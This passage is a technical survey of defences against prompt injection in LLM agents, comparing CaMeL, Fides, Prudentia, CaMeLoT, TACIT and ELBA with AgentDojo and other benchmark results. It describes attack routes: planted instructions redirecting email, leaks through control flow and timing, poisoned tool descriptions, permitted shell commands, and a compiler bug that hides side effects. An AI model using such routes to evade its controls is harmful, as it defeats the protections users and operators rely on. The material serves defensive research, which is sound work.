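But if Ann plants the text and gives her own address, the policy allows the email because she may read the notes. She learns nothing new, but Bob doesn't get the email. Costa and colleagues also note that policies based on readers limit what an injection can achieve but do not prevent the injection. A stricter policy that accepted only trusted addresses would stop Ann, but it would also block the email to Bob when nobody has planted anything, since his real address comes from the same file.

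The wrong file passes, because Bob may read the budget notes and the tags don't record which meeting the user meant.

CaMeL doesn't catch the made-up functions in advance either. It checks while the program runs, so, like ordinary Python, it detects each one only when the program reaches it.

### Leaks through control flow

A program can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere:

```python
question = "Is the merger going ahead?"
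answer = ask_model(question, notes.text)
if answer == "yes":
    send_email(to=carol, body="Lunch at one?")
```

Carol isn't allowed to read the notes, but if she knows the program, she can infer from the lunch invitation what they contain about the merger. In CaMeL's normal mode, a value takes on only the tags of the values used to compute it. The text of the email is a constant, so it carries none of the notes' tags, and a policy based on allowed readers permits the email. In strict mode, everything inside an `if` or a `for` also takes on the tags of the condition or list that controls it. The invitation then has the same allowed readers as the notes, so the policy blocks it.

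Strict mode also matters for prompt injection, because hostile text in the notes can change the answer from "no" to "yes" and so determine whether the email goes out.

Costa and colleagues define the weaker guarantee, *explicit secrecy*, for agents that choose one call at a time. If two sets of data differ only in their secrets and the agent follows the same path on both, an outsider sees the same effects. The guarantee doesn't cover what the outsider can infer from the path itself. They consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive for these agents, because it would practically rule out visible actions after the agent had read anything secret.

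Writing the program in advance helps here, because the interpreter can determine where a branch ends and doesn't have to treat every later call as dependent on the secret. Strict mode will still block more legitimate calls than normal mode, because what a program should do often depends on the data it reads.

Some leaks remain in both modes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the company SentinelAI, mentions errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value and running times that vary with a secret. Tallam and Miller propose that functions return failures as ordinary values and that sensitive operations always take their maximum time, but they did not build or test either change. They also recommend switching strict mode on automatically when a loop's length depends on a secret.

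### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", and Tallam and Miller give its completion rate as 67%. Three papers report lower rates from separate runs. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) present competing defences and test CaMeL for comparison. Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), who extended CaMeL, ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks.

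| Run of CaMeL | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0% |
| *Kairos* | 40.4% | 37.0% | 0.4% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 50.5% | not tested | not tested |

In the *Kairos* tests, the same agent without a defence completed 87.0% of tasks when it was not under attack, and 28.3% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, almost no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks.

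CaMeL's 0.4% corresponds to two successful attacks, apparently both in the travel suite. These attacks may have changed only the agent's answer, as in AgentDojo's example of a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel. CaMeL's policies check tool calls, so they don't cover such cases.

These runs may understate what CaMeL can do. Designers of competing systems have little incentive to tune it, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of the released code. The models also differed between runs.

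The run by Nikolaou and colleagues is more informative because it separates faulty programs from blocked ones. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the program did not do what the user wanted in either CaMeL or the extended system, and Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce this number. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks. Only the extended system completed the remaining nine, and CaMeL probably failed most of these because it blocked a call. CaMeL's policies therefore stopped between 17 and 26 legitimate tasks, even though there was no attacker.

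The blocks differed between suites. In the travel suite, the two systems blocked no task in common, and half of the programs failed on their own. In banking, both systems blocked 6 of the 16 tasks. One banking task is to pay the bill in a particular file, so the payee and the amount have to come from that file. A policy that accepts only trusted payees must stop this payment or ask the user about it, even if the bill is genuine. A better model wouldn't avoid this, because the payee's details would still come from the file.

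### When the next step depends on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer solve it regardless of what the data contain. If *S*(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the stored data are *d*, the condition is that at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible data *d*

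Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the program can pass them along without reading them. Summarizing the emails is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. The paper's example of a task that is not data-independent is completing whatever is due today in a to-do app. The list might include a payment, a phone call or a calendar change, and the planner has to read it to find out.

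*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that a plan in CaMeL cannot depend on tool results. Tool results cannot change the program's text, but they can determine which branches run. For example, a CaMeL program can ask a quarantined model whether an invoice is overdue and send a reminder only if it is. The to-do list is harder to handle this way because the privileged model would have to write a branch for every item that might be on it.

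*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this kind of planning to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes one plan in advance, with loops and branches for what the screen might show, and a quarantined vision model reads the screenshots. Hostile text on the screen can't add a new action, but it might make the plan take the wrong branch. A further check therefore stops the run if it detects an attack.

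Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner keep planning after it has seen data. It hides untrusted results in variables, as Willison proposed, but the planner may open a variable when it needs the contents. From then on, the system treats the planner's context as untrusted, and the policies block consequential calls. Fides also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because that answer can influence the agent by only one bit, and reject free text from the same email.

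With its policies switched on, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, both of which are now old models.

Prudentia, the system by Kolluri and colleagues, extends Fides by giving the planner the policies and labels, so that it can avoid steps the policies would block. It also lets the planner ask the user to vouch for a whole text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But the system then treats everything in the email as trusted, including any injected line the user overlooked.

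### Policies and approval requests

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL covers the 74 tools in the AgentDojo benchmark with 28 policies for those that have side effects and tagging rules for the output of the other 46. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest a dedicated policy language such as Rego, in which companies can share common rules and test them separately.

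Kolluri and colleagues argue that two rules are enough for most practical cases, including AgentDojo: a call with consequences must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. Tagging each tool's output would probably take more effort than writing the rules, because somebody has to know who can edit a file or see a calendar event.

CaMeL also places a burden on users, because in a real product most of the calls it blocked in AgentDojo would presumably become approval requests. Willison is nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies. Anthropic's study gives some support to his concern, since most of its testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

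Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like CaMeL because it sets a secure agent working without human approval against an unprotected agent that may do anything. Real products often require approval before every consequential action, so the team counted how many approvals each agent would need on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks every time needed 48.2 approvals on average, while Fides needed 18.8.

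They also measured how many tasks each agent completed without any approval:

| Agent, with o3-mini | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential calls | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

This is a good argument for labels in general, although the researchers did not run CaMeL and involved no real users. They also counted an action as safe once it satisfied the policy. They point out that a person who approves every action might also notice misunderstandings or hallucinations, which the labels do not detect. In the email task, an agent that asked before every email would give the user a chance to notice the wrong file, while CaMeL would send it without asking.

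### False text and the limits of trust

An attacker can also target the user. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the user asks for a summary, the quarantined model may repeat the instruction, and the user may follow it. The program makes no forbidden call, so no policy applies. Willison warned of this in 2023, giving the example of a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a website in return for a picture of a monkey.

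The tags could help, because an interface can use them to show which parts of an answer came from an untrusted document. Kolluri and colleagues suggest something similar for approval requests. Tallam and Miller propose having another model check every answer for suspicious instructions. Willison generally distrusts such filters, but he said this case might be an exception, because a false warning does little harm.

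CaMeL also trusts the user's request, including anything the user has pasted into it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured similar task completion for CaMeL and its own system, and points out a related problem in longer conversations. A value loses its tags once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. If a user asks a follow-up question about a summary, for instance, and the privileged model receives the summary as context, the model has read untrusted text before writing its next program.

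An attacker can also use tool descriptions, which the privileged model reads in order to write the program. A malicious description can cause the model to add a step that emails the attacker. The attacker's address would then be a constant in the program, and constants count as trusted, so the email policy above would allow the message. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned tool descriptions from the attacks that CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia are meant to stop.

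### Checking the program before it runs

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) also has the model write the whole program first, but proposes that software verify it before it runs. The model writes a workflow in JSON, and a rule might forbid any path from fetched emails to the body of a message sent outside the company. This rule would catch the email added by a malicious tool description. Existing code analysers such as CodeQL can search for such paths. For harder properties, Meijer suggests a solver such as Z3, which decides whether logical formulas can be true. In his example, a user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a workflow that deletes `*.txt`. This workflow satisfies the condition that both files are gone, so somebody has to think to specify that all other files must remain. The article reports no experiments. Meijer's later talk, *Return of the Theorem*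 (2026), proposes checking plans against formal business rules with similar solvers.

Nikolaou and colleagues built a check of this kind for CaMeL, called CaMeLoT. It translates the program into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A model checker then examines every path through these states for violations. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a description of that path and prompts it to write a new program. A CaMeL policy applies to one call at a time, but CaMeLoT's rules can cover the whole run. For example, a rule can require that every security ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on.

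The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security analyst's assistant, such as one that cuts a computer off from the network without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed most of the plans so that catching them requires rules CaMeL can't express, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often that difference matters.

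CaMeLoT can't replace the runtime checks, because it can't determine in advance who will be able to read a file when the program runs. In one of the paper's examples, which is almost the same as the email task, a program extracts Bob's address from a channel's messages and then writes to him. Under a rule that recipients must be trusted, CaMeLoT rejects the program before it reads any messages, even if nobody has tampered with them.

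## TACIT uses Scala types to list what code can touch

TACIT ("Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types") also checks a program before it runs, but it uses the compiler of an existing language. The model writes Scala, a general-purpose language, and each function's type lists the files, network connections and other resources the function can reach. If the compiler finds that a program could use a resource where it shouldn't, none of the program runs. Martin Odersky, who designed Scala, built TACIT with colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, and they describe it in the conference paper *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (2026).

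Unlike CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, TACIT tracks what a piece of code can do. Odersky and colleagues mainly want to keep secrets from the model that drives the agent. They assume this model runs in another company's cloud and treat it as untrusted, even as willing to work with an attacker.

### Capture checking

A function can hold on to a capability without showing it. In these two lines, `out` is an object that gives access to a file:

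```scala
val save  = (text: String) => out.write(text)
val shout = (text: String) => text.toUpperCase
```

An ordinary type records only what goes into a function and what comes out. Scala's *capture checking* adds a *capture set*, the set of capabilities that the function may hold:

| Function | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `save` | `String ->{out} Unit` | Takes text, returns nothing useful, may use `out` |
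| `shout` | `String -> String` | Takes text, returns text, holds no capability |

A plain arrow means the set is empty, so the function is pure. The compiler finds the capabilities a function uses from the variables in its body, including capabilities held by other objects. For example, a logger that writes to the file `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, so a function can't hide its use of the file by going through the logger. *Capturing Types* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and others, 2023) sets out the theory.

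The capture set is an upper limit, because a function may hold a capability and never use it. The compiler accepts a function with a smaller set where a larger one is allowed, but not the reverse. For example, a program can pass `shout` to any code that expects a function from text to text, but it can't pass `save` to code that requires a plain arrow.

### A wrapper for secrets

TACIT uses this rule to protect confidential data. When a program reads a file in a folder that the developer has marked as secret, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code has no function that takes the text out. It can use `map`, which runs a function on the hidden value and wraps the result again:

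```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `map` accepts only pure functions. Here the compiler accepts the second line and rejects the third:

```scala
val key  = readClassified("secrets/github.txt")
val size = key.map(k => k.length)
key.map(k => println(k))
```

Counting characters needs no capability, but printing does, so the function in the last line has a non-empty capture set. The compiler reports that this capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", and the model can read the message and try again. Writing the key to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason.

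Odersky and colleagues call this feature *local purity*. The program may read files and send messages, but a library can require that a particular computation does neither. Quasar separates every external call from the rest of the program, whereas a Scala function may mix computation with side effects as long as its type shows it.

### A permission that ends with its block

Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. To use files, a program calls `requestFileSystem` with a folder and a block of code, and TACIT passes the block a capability for that folder:

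```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("plan.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file afterwards, when the permission should have ended. This function has the type `() ->{fs} String`, but `fs` exists only inside the block. The block's result can't have a type that mentions `fs`, so the compiler rejects the program. If the block read the file immediately and returned the text, the compiler would accept the program, because a plain string holds no capability.

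A library can therefore grant access for one step without letting later steps keep it. But the file's text can leave the block, and if the file isn't secret, a later step may send that text anywhere the step is allowed to write. `requestFileSystem` also requires its own capability, so a program can't open a folder inside `map`.

### Safe mode

The guarantee depends on three properties. *Capability safety* means a program can't forge a capability or stop the compiler from tracking one. *Capability completeness* means every effect relevant to safety requires a capability, except those the system can contain while the program runs. The third property is local purity. Another language could provide all three, and Odersky and colleagues list Haskell as a candidate.

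Ordinary Scala doesn't have the first property. A programmer can use a type cast, which tells the compiler to treat a value as something else, and so pass `save` off as a pure function. *Safe mode* removes such features from the language. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, the official documentation, it imposes six restrictions:

- no unchecked type casts or pattern matches
- no features from the library module for unsafe capture operations
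- no annotations that switch off checks
- no reflection, which lets a program find and call functions by name while it runs
- capture checking always on, including for changes to data
- no global objects except those that are themselves safe

Safe mode still allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. These can leak information because code inside `map` could be written to fail only when a secret starts with a certain letter. Tracking exceptions in types would be too cumbersome because almost any line can run out of memory or divide by zero. TACIT instead catches each exception as the program runs and turns it into an ordinary value, which it can wrap like any other secret. This makes mistakes hard to find. In the AgentDojo version of TACIT, an error inside `map` produces no message for the model, and the user gets an empty answer.

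In March 2026, TACIT's software did not yet use the compiler's safe mode, which its design called for. lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's repository page, stated that a validator instead searched the submitted code for forbidden text patterns. Capture checking was already active, so the patterns only had to find unsafe features, but a list of patterns can miss a new way of writing the same thing. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the documentation, describes an option to use safe mode. It lists that option as on by default in one place but describes the validator as the default in another. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* notes that in spring 2026 the mode existed only in nightly builds of the compiler.

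### The trusted model and the two outputs

An agent that can't read secrets can still work with them by passing them to another model. TACIT provides a function called `chat` for this:

```scala
val doc = readClassified("secrets/contract.txt")
val summary = chat("Summarize:", doc)
println(summary)
```

`chat` sends the contract to a model the user trusts with the contents, such as one on the user's own computer. This model has no tools, and `chat` returns the model's answer wrapped. `println` then shows the summary in the user's terminal but sends the agent's model only the text `Classified(****)`.

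The wrapper stays in place for the rest of the conversation, whereas CaMeL would lose its tags when the user asked a follow-up question. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result, again without seeing the number.

TACIT treats `chat` as a pure function because its type lists no capability, even though `chat` calls another model. Its purity depends on the model service keeping nothing from one request to the next, which the compiler can't check.

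The wrapper forces the agent to write the function for `map` without seeing the data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of whom also worked on TACIT, propose a way around this in *LACUNA*. In their system, a program can contain a call such as `agent[Int]("count the penalties")`, which a model replaces with code when the program reaches it. The compiler checks the new code as if a programmer had written it there. If the call is inside `map` and goes to the trusted local model, that model can read the contract and write code to suit it. The code still has to be pure, so the secret stays inside the wrapper.

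### The trusted base

A user of TACIT has to trust the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled program, the local model and TACIT's own library. The library and the wrapper are about 1,000 lines of Scala that all agents can share. Each new set of tools needs a description in Scala, typically a few hundred lines, and somebody has to decide which folders count as secret.

Library authors can add a module to the trusted base by marking it `@assumeSafe`, which lets agent code call it. They may need to do this when a module uses a feature that safe mode forbids, such as a hidden variable in which a cache stores earlier results. The compiler doesn't check that the module is safe, so the author of the cache has to make sure that it stores only results of previous calls and that the function behind it always returns the same result for the same input. The compiler also assumes that most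 of Scala's standard library is safe.

TACIT connects to an existing agent as an MCP server, so the agent can bypass it simply by using other tools. Claude Code, for example, has its own file and shell tools, which don't go through the Scala compiler. The project recommends turning them off.

### Tests with planted secrets

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a folder of secrets that contained access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which, such as summarizing a confidential incident report, involved the secrets. They paired each task with 10 prompt injections, which ranged from notes in the program's comments to finished Scala code for reading the secret files. In another 11 requests, a malicious user asked for the keys directly or posed as an administrator in an emergency.

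Each of the 131 cases ran with and without the wrapper. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Cases | Secure with wrapper | Secure without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
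| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The wrapper prevented 13 leaks, 10 of them from the malicious requests. The injections were a weak test because only 3 of 240 succeeded even without protection. None of the attacks that Odersky and colleagues describe uses timing or external commands, the two routes they say the type system can't block. A perfect score on fixed attacks mostly shows that the software has no obvious hole. The type rule is a stronger reason to expect the same result from other models, because it applies equally to code from any source.

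The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful in this test. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% of the ordinary tasks with it and 88.3% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup caused Sonnet's difference, because without the wrapper the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

### TACIT and CaMeL on AgentDojo

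Odersky and colleagues also moved the four AgentDojo suites to TACIT and ran two of the models from CaMeL's evaluation. They took CaMeL's figures from its paper instead of running it again. The table shows the share of tasks completed. The percentages match counts of task and injection pairs (56.9% is 82 of 144 in banking), so they appear to be utility under attack.

| Suite | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
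|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The TACIT paper calls its results comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous to TACIT. With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in every suite, averaging 57% across the suites against CaMeL's 72%. With Gemini, TACIT had the higher average only because CaMeL almost completely failed in the travel suite.

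Both systems stopped nearly all attacks. With Gemini, neither let an attack through in 963 attempts, and with o4-mini each let one through. In the attack that got past TACIT, the user wanted to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer. AgentDojo checks for the other hotel's name in the answer, so it counted the attack as successful. Odersky and colleagues reasonably object that showing public reviews to the user broke no rule.

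It is less clear that capture checking explains the other results. A task such as paying the bill in a file requires an amount and an account number from wrapped text. A program can use those values directly only inside `map`, where it could not call `sendMoney` if that function needed a capability. But `sendMoney`'s published signature lists no capability, and the model's instructions include a warning that any side effect inside `map` happens immediately. TACIT therefore seems to have allowed payments and emails from inside `map` in this test. If so, the agent was safe mainly because it never read the planted text, which is the same protection that Willison's dual-model pattern provides. An injection that changed the account number could still have redirected a payment.

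CaMeL's interpreter runs a subset of Python in which programs can't define their own functions. Allowing such functions would make programs harder to check before they run, because working out exactly which functions each call can reach takes exponential time in the worst case. Capture checking avoids this search because each function's type includes its capture set. The compiler can therefore check each function separately, and checking a typical program takes less than a second.

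### Can models write this kind of Scala?

Capture checking is still an experimental Scala feature, so models' training data contains little code that uses it. To find out whether this matters, Odersky and colleagues compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which consists of customer-service conversations, and on SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real software problems. They averaged the τ²-bench results over 10 runs per task.

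| Model and benchmark | Tool calls | TACIT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% | +1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% | +3.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% | +2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% | +0.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% | −1.7 |

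The loss on SWE-bench Lite is five problems and could easily be chance. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains on τ²-bench to typed results and the compiler's error messages. But the τ²-bench tools, such as `cancelReservation`, list no capabilities in their published signatures, so these runs show that models can write typed Scala but provide less evidence about capabilities. SWE-bench Lite tests capabilities more directly because it required permission blocks for files and commands, but it was run with only one model.

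Few programs failed to compile. On τ²-bench, 0.3% to 7.9% needed another attempt, depending on the model and the subject, and these needed 1.1 to 1.4 retries on average. Many errors were unrelated to security, such as code that did not handle a missing value, or a string with one dollar sign where Scala requires two.

LACUNA did worse on the same benchmark. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is large, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs in the retail conversations, or about seven new attempts per task. With a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3% of programs in retail and 89% in telecom. LACUNA requires more of the model than TACIT does, since the generated code also controls the agent's loop, and its tests ran with the models'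 reasoning switched off. Still, TACIT's low retry rates may not carry over to harder programs or weaker models.

### External commands and other limits

The compiler knows nothing about programs outside Scala. TACIT lets an agent run external commands from a list, and their output comes back as plain text:

```scala
requestExecPermission(Set("cat")) {
  val key = execOutput("cat", List("secrets/github.txt"))
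  println(key)
}
```

If TACIT allows `cat`, the standard command that prints a file, then `key` is an ordinary string without a wrapper, and the agent's model can read it. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for external commands is only as good as the list of permitted commands.

An administrator can easily allow too many commands. By default, TACIT blocks dangerous commands, including `cat`, Python and the shells. According to Glama, this block list no longer applies once an administrator supplies a list of allowed commands, and the example in the documentation allows `java`, `scala` and `make`. Each of these can run arbitrary code, so an agent that is allowed to write files could write a program and run it outside the type system. Odersky and colleagues name `sbt`, a build tool, as a safe command, although its build files are Scala programs. They recommend adding a sandbox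 for security-critical systems.

Network access has a similar weakness. The agent itself lists the servers its program can contact, using `requestNetwork`. An administrator can set an outer limit, but otherwise the agent's list is the only limit. The later version of TACIT can also send wrapped data to a permitted server, for example to log in with a secret key. Based on the documentation, a hijacked agent without an outer limit could list the attacker's server and send it the secret, which the compiler would still treat as wrapped.

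`Classified` also protects only against reading. An agent can wrap any text and write it to a secret file, including the file that controls who can log in to the computer. The documentation describes this risk and a setting that blocks such writes.

Some information can leak through timing. The function passed to `map` might count to a billion if a key starts with "a" and finish at once otherwise, and the agent could measure the difference. Each test reveals only one bit, but the types don't stop an agent from repeating it for the next letter. A program that never finishes can leak information in the same way. TACIT can set a time limit, though a pure calculation may continue in the background after the limit passes.

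### Errors in the checker

All these guarantees assume that the compiler never accepts an impure function as pure. It has done so in the past. In a 2024 bug report, Linyxus (2024), in *Polymorphic capture functions can be exploited to hide captures*, gave an example that looks like this with different names:

```scala
def runAll[K^](tasks: List[() ->{K^} Unit]): Unit =
  tasks.foreach(task => task())

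def disguise(action: () => Unit): () -> Unit =
  () => runAll(action :: Nil)
```

`disguise` takes any function, including one that prints or sends something, and returns a function that runs it but has a pure type. An agent could have used `disguise` to print a secret from inside `map`. The developers have fixed the error. Lightrun's *Unsound application of boxed functions*, a copy of another report, describes a different program that the compiler wrongly accepted.

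Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system behind capture checking, but these proofs cover a model of the language, and the compiler could still contain mistakes. Odersky and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that safe mode delivers capability safety and local purity. Zhao and colleagues tested about 400 combinations of surrounding code and generated code, and the compiler accepted or rejected all of them correctly. Such tests find known kinds of errors but could miss new ones that an attacker would look for.

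No independent group appears to have published a test of TACIT by October 2026. The closest thing to outside use is CapybaraClaw, an agent that EPFL and the company VirtusLab are building on TACIT, according to Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*.

### The email task in TACIT

The AgentDojo version of TACIT has all the functions that the email task needs. File searches return wrapped results, so the rest of the program goes inside `map`, where `prompt` calls the second model:

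```scala
searchFiles("meeting notes").map { files =>
  val notes = files.maxBy(_.lastModified)
  val question = "What is Bob's email address?\n"
  val address = prompt(question + notes.content)
  val attached = Attachment.FileRef(notes.id)
  sendEmail(List(address), "Notes", "", Some(List(attached)))
}
```

The published type of `sendEmail` lists no capability, so the compiler accepts the program, and if the notes contain a prompt injection, the attacker receives them. If a developer adds a capability for sending mail to the type, the compiler rejects the program before the search runs. It does so even when the notes are clean, so Bob gets no email.

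CaMeL could tell these cases apart because its tags record who may read the notes, but `Classified` has no list of readers. A developer could add a runtime check like CaMeL's by writing a mail function that takes a wrapped address and compares it with the user's contacts before sending. Scala's documentation instead outlines a mail function that shows each message to the user and asks for confirmation. Odersky and colleagues see their library as the natural place for runtime checks but leave them to future work.

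If the developer doesn't mark the notes as secret, the program handles them as ordinary text. An agent with permission to send email may then send them to anyone. The agent's model may also read the planted line and could follow it in the next program it writes.

With TACIT, the Scala compiler finds no definition for the made-up functions `most_recent` and `mark_as_sent`, so it rejects the whole program before the email is sent. The compiler also checks the type of `files` before the program runs, so it catches a made-up method such as `files.most_recent()`, which Quasar can't reliably detect in advance. This protection covers one submitted program at a time. If the agent sends the email in one program and calls `mark_as_sent` in the next, the email has already gone out when the compiler rejects the second program.

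The budget notes pass every check because picking the wrong file doesn't break any type rule. The wrapper also makes this mistake harder to notice, because it hides the file's name and contents from the agent's model.

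## ELBA makes Haskell types the policy for an agent

ELBA is a Haskell library that lets a developer call a language model like an ordinary function and declare the type of the result. The model answers with a Haskell program, which runs only if the compiler finds that it has the declared type. TACIT also uses types to limit what generated code can access, but ELBA applies the same check to the developer's own code around the agent, since the developer and the model both write in Haskell. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, call the approach *language-based agent control*. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) call the software TypeGuard, apparently an earlier name.

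The library adds one function to Haskell:

```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the types and functions the generated program may use, `Prompt` is the request, and `t` can be any type. ELBA sends the model the definitions, the request, and the expected type, then checks the program the model returns. If the check fails, the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again. Once a program passes, a Haskell interpreter runs it and returns its result to the code that called `agent`.

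The developer often doesn't have to write the type, because Haskell infers it from the surrounding code. If a program asks an agent to "parse this" and then sorts the results with a function that compares dates, the agent must return a date. ELBA makes the vague request precise by passing the inferred type to the model.

### Effects in Haskell's types

In Haskell, text has the type `String`, but reading a file gives an `IO String`, which is an action that produces text when it runs. A program can't pass this action to a function that expects text, such as `words`, which splits a text into words. It has to chain the two steps:

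```haskell
do text <- readFile "notes.txt"
   return (length (words text))
```

This program counts the words in a file, and its type is `IO Int`, an action that produces an integer. Two operations make such programs possible:

```haskell
return :: a -> IO a
(>>=)  :: IO a -> (a -> IO b) -> IO b
```

`return` turns a plain value into an action that does nothing except produce that value. The other operation, written as an arrow in the program above, runs an action and passes its result to the next one. A type with these two operations is a *monad* if they obey three laws, one of which is that adding a `return` to a chain changes nothing. Both operations produce an `IO` action, and neither turns an action back into a plain value. A program can refer to an action without running it, but it can run the action only as part of its own result, whose type then includes `IO`.

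Chaining also fixes the order of the steps. In a `do` block, a line that reads a file runs only after an earlier line that saves it has finished, but the program doesn't automatically overlap slow calls as Quasar does.

Zhou and colleagues use a calculator to show what this means for an agent:

```haskell
calculate :: String -> Int
calculate query = agent arithmetic query
```

Suppose the calculator is a public website, and a visitor asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. A model that complies might write a program that calls `system`, the function for shell commands, and then returns 120. But `system` returns an `IO` action, so the program has the type `IO Int` where ELBA expects `Int`. ELBA rejects the program before running it, even if the model failed to detect the attack.

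They also say that the type `Int` rules out exceptions, which is too strong. A Haskell program of type `Int` can still divide by zero, stop with an error or run forever. It can also return 121, because the type limits what the program does but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

The type of `agent` contains no `IO`, even though calling a model is a side effect. A pure function should return the same answer for the same input, so Zhou and colleagues suggest storing the model's answers when a program needs them to stay the same. Confidentiality is harder to restore, because nothing in the published type stops a program from putting private text into a subagent's prompt. The company that runs the model can therefore see whatever the agents read. ELBA implicitly trusts this company, which TACIT treats as a possible attacker.

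### Custom effects and hidden constructors

An agent that can only compute is of little use, but `IO` permits every kind of input and output. A developer can define a narrower type in between. In the main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in BibTeX, a common file format for citations, and every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer writes a small library along these lines:

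```haskell
module BibLib (Trusted, BibIO, dblpSearch,
               dblpFetchBib, appendToBibFile) where

newtype Trusted a = MakeTrusted a
newtype BibIO a   = MakeBibIO (IO a)

dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The list in parentheses contains the names that other code may use. It includes the types `Trusted` and `BibIO` but leaves out `MakeTrusted` and `MakeBibIO`, the *constructors* that produce values of these types. Code outside the library can therefore get a `Trusted Bib` only from `dblpFetchBib`, and it can't turn an arbitrary `IO` action into a `BibIO` action.

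The developer then asks the agent for a program of type `BibIO ()`, an action that returns no useful result. The model can search, sort by year, filter by conference and append what it finds. If it makes up a citation, the citation has the plain type `Bib`, which `appendToBibFile` doesn't accept. If it tries to write to the file directly with Haskell's standard `writeFile`, it gets an `IO` action, which can't be used in a `BibIO` program.

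A conventional agent could get the same guarantee from a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it to the file. But without code, the model would have to read every entry to find, say, the earliest paper.

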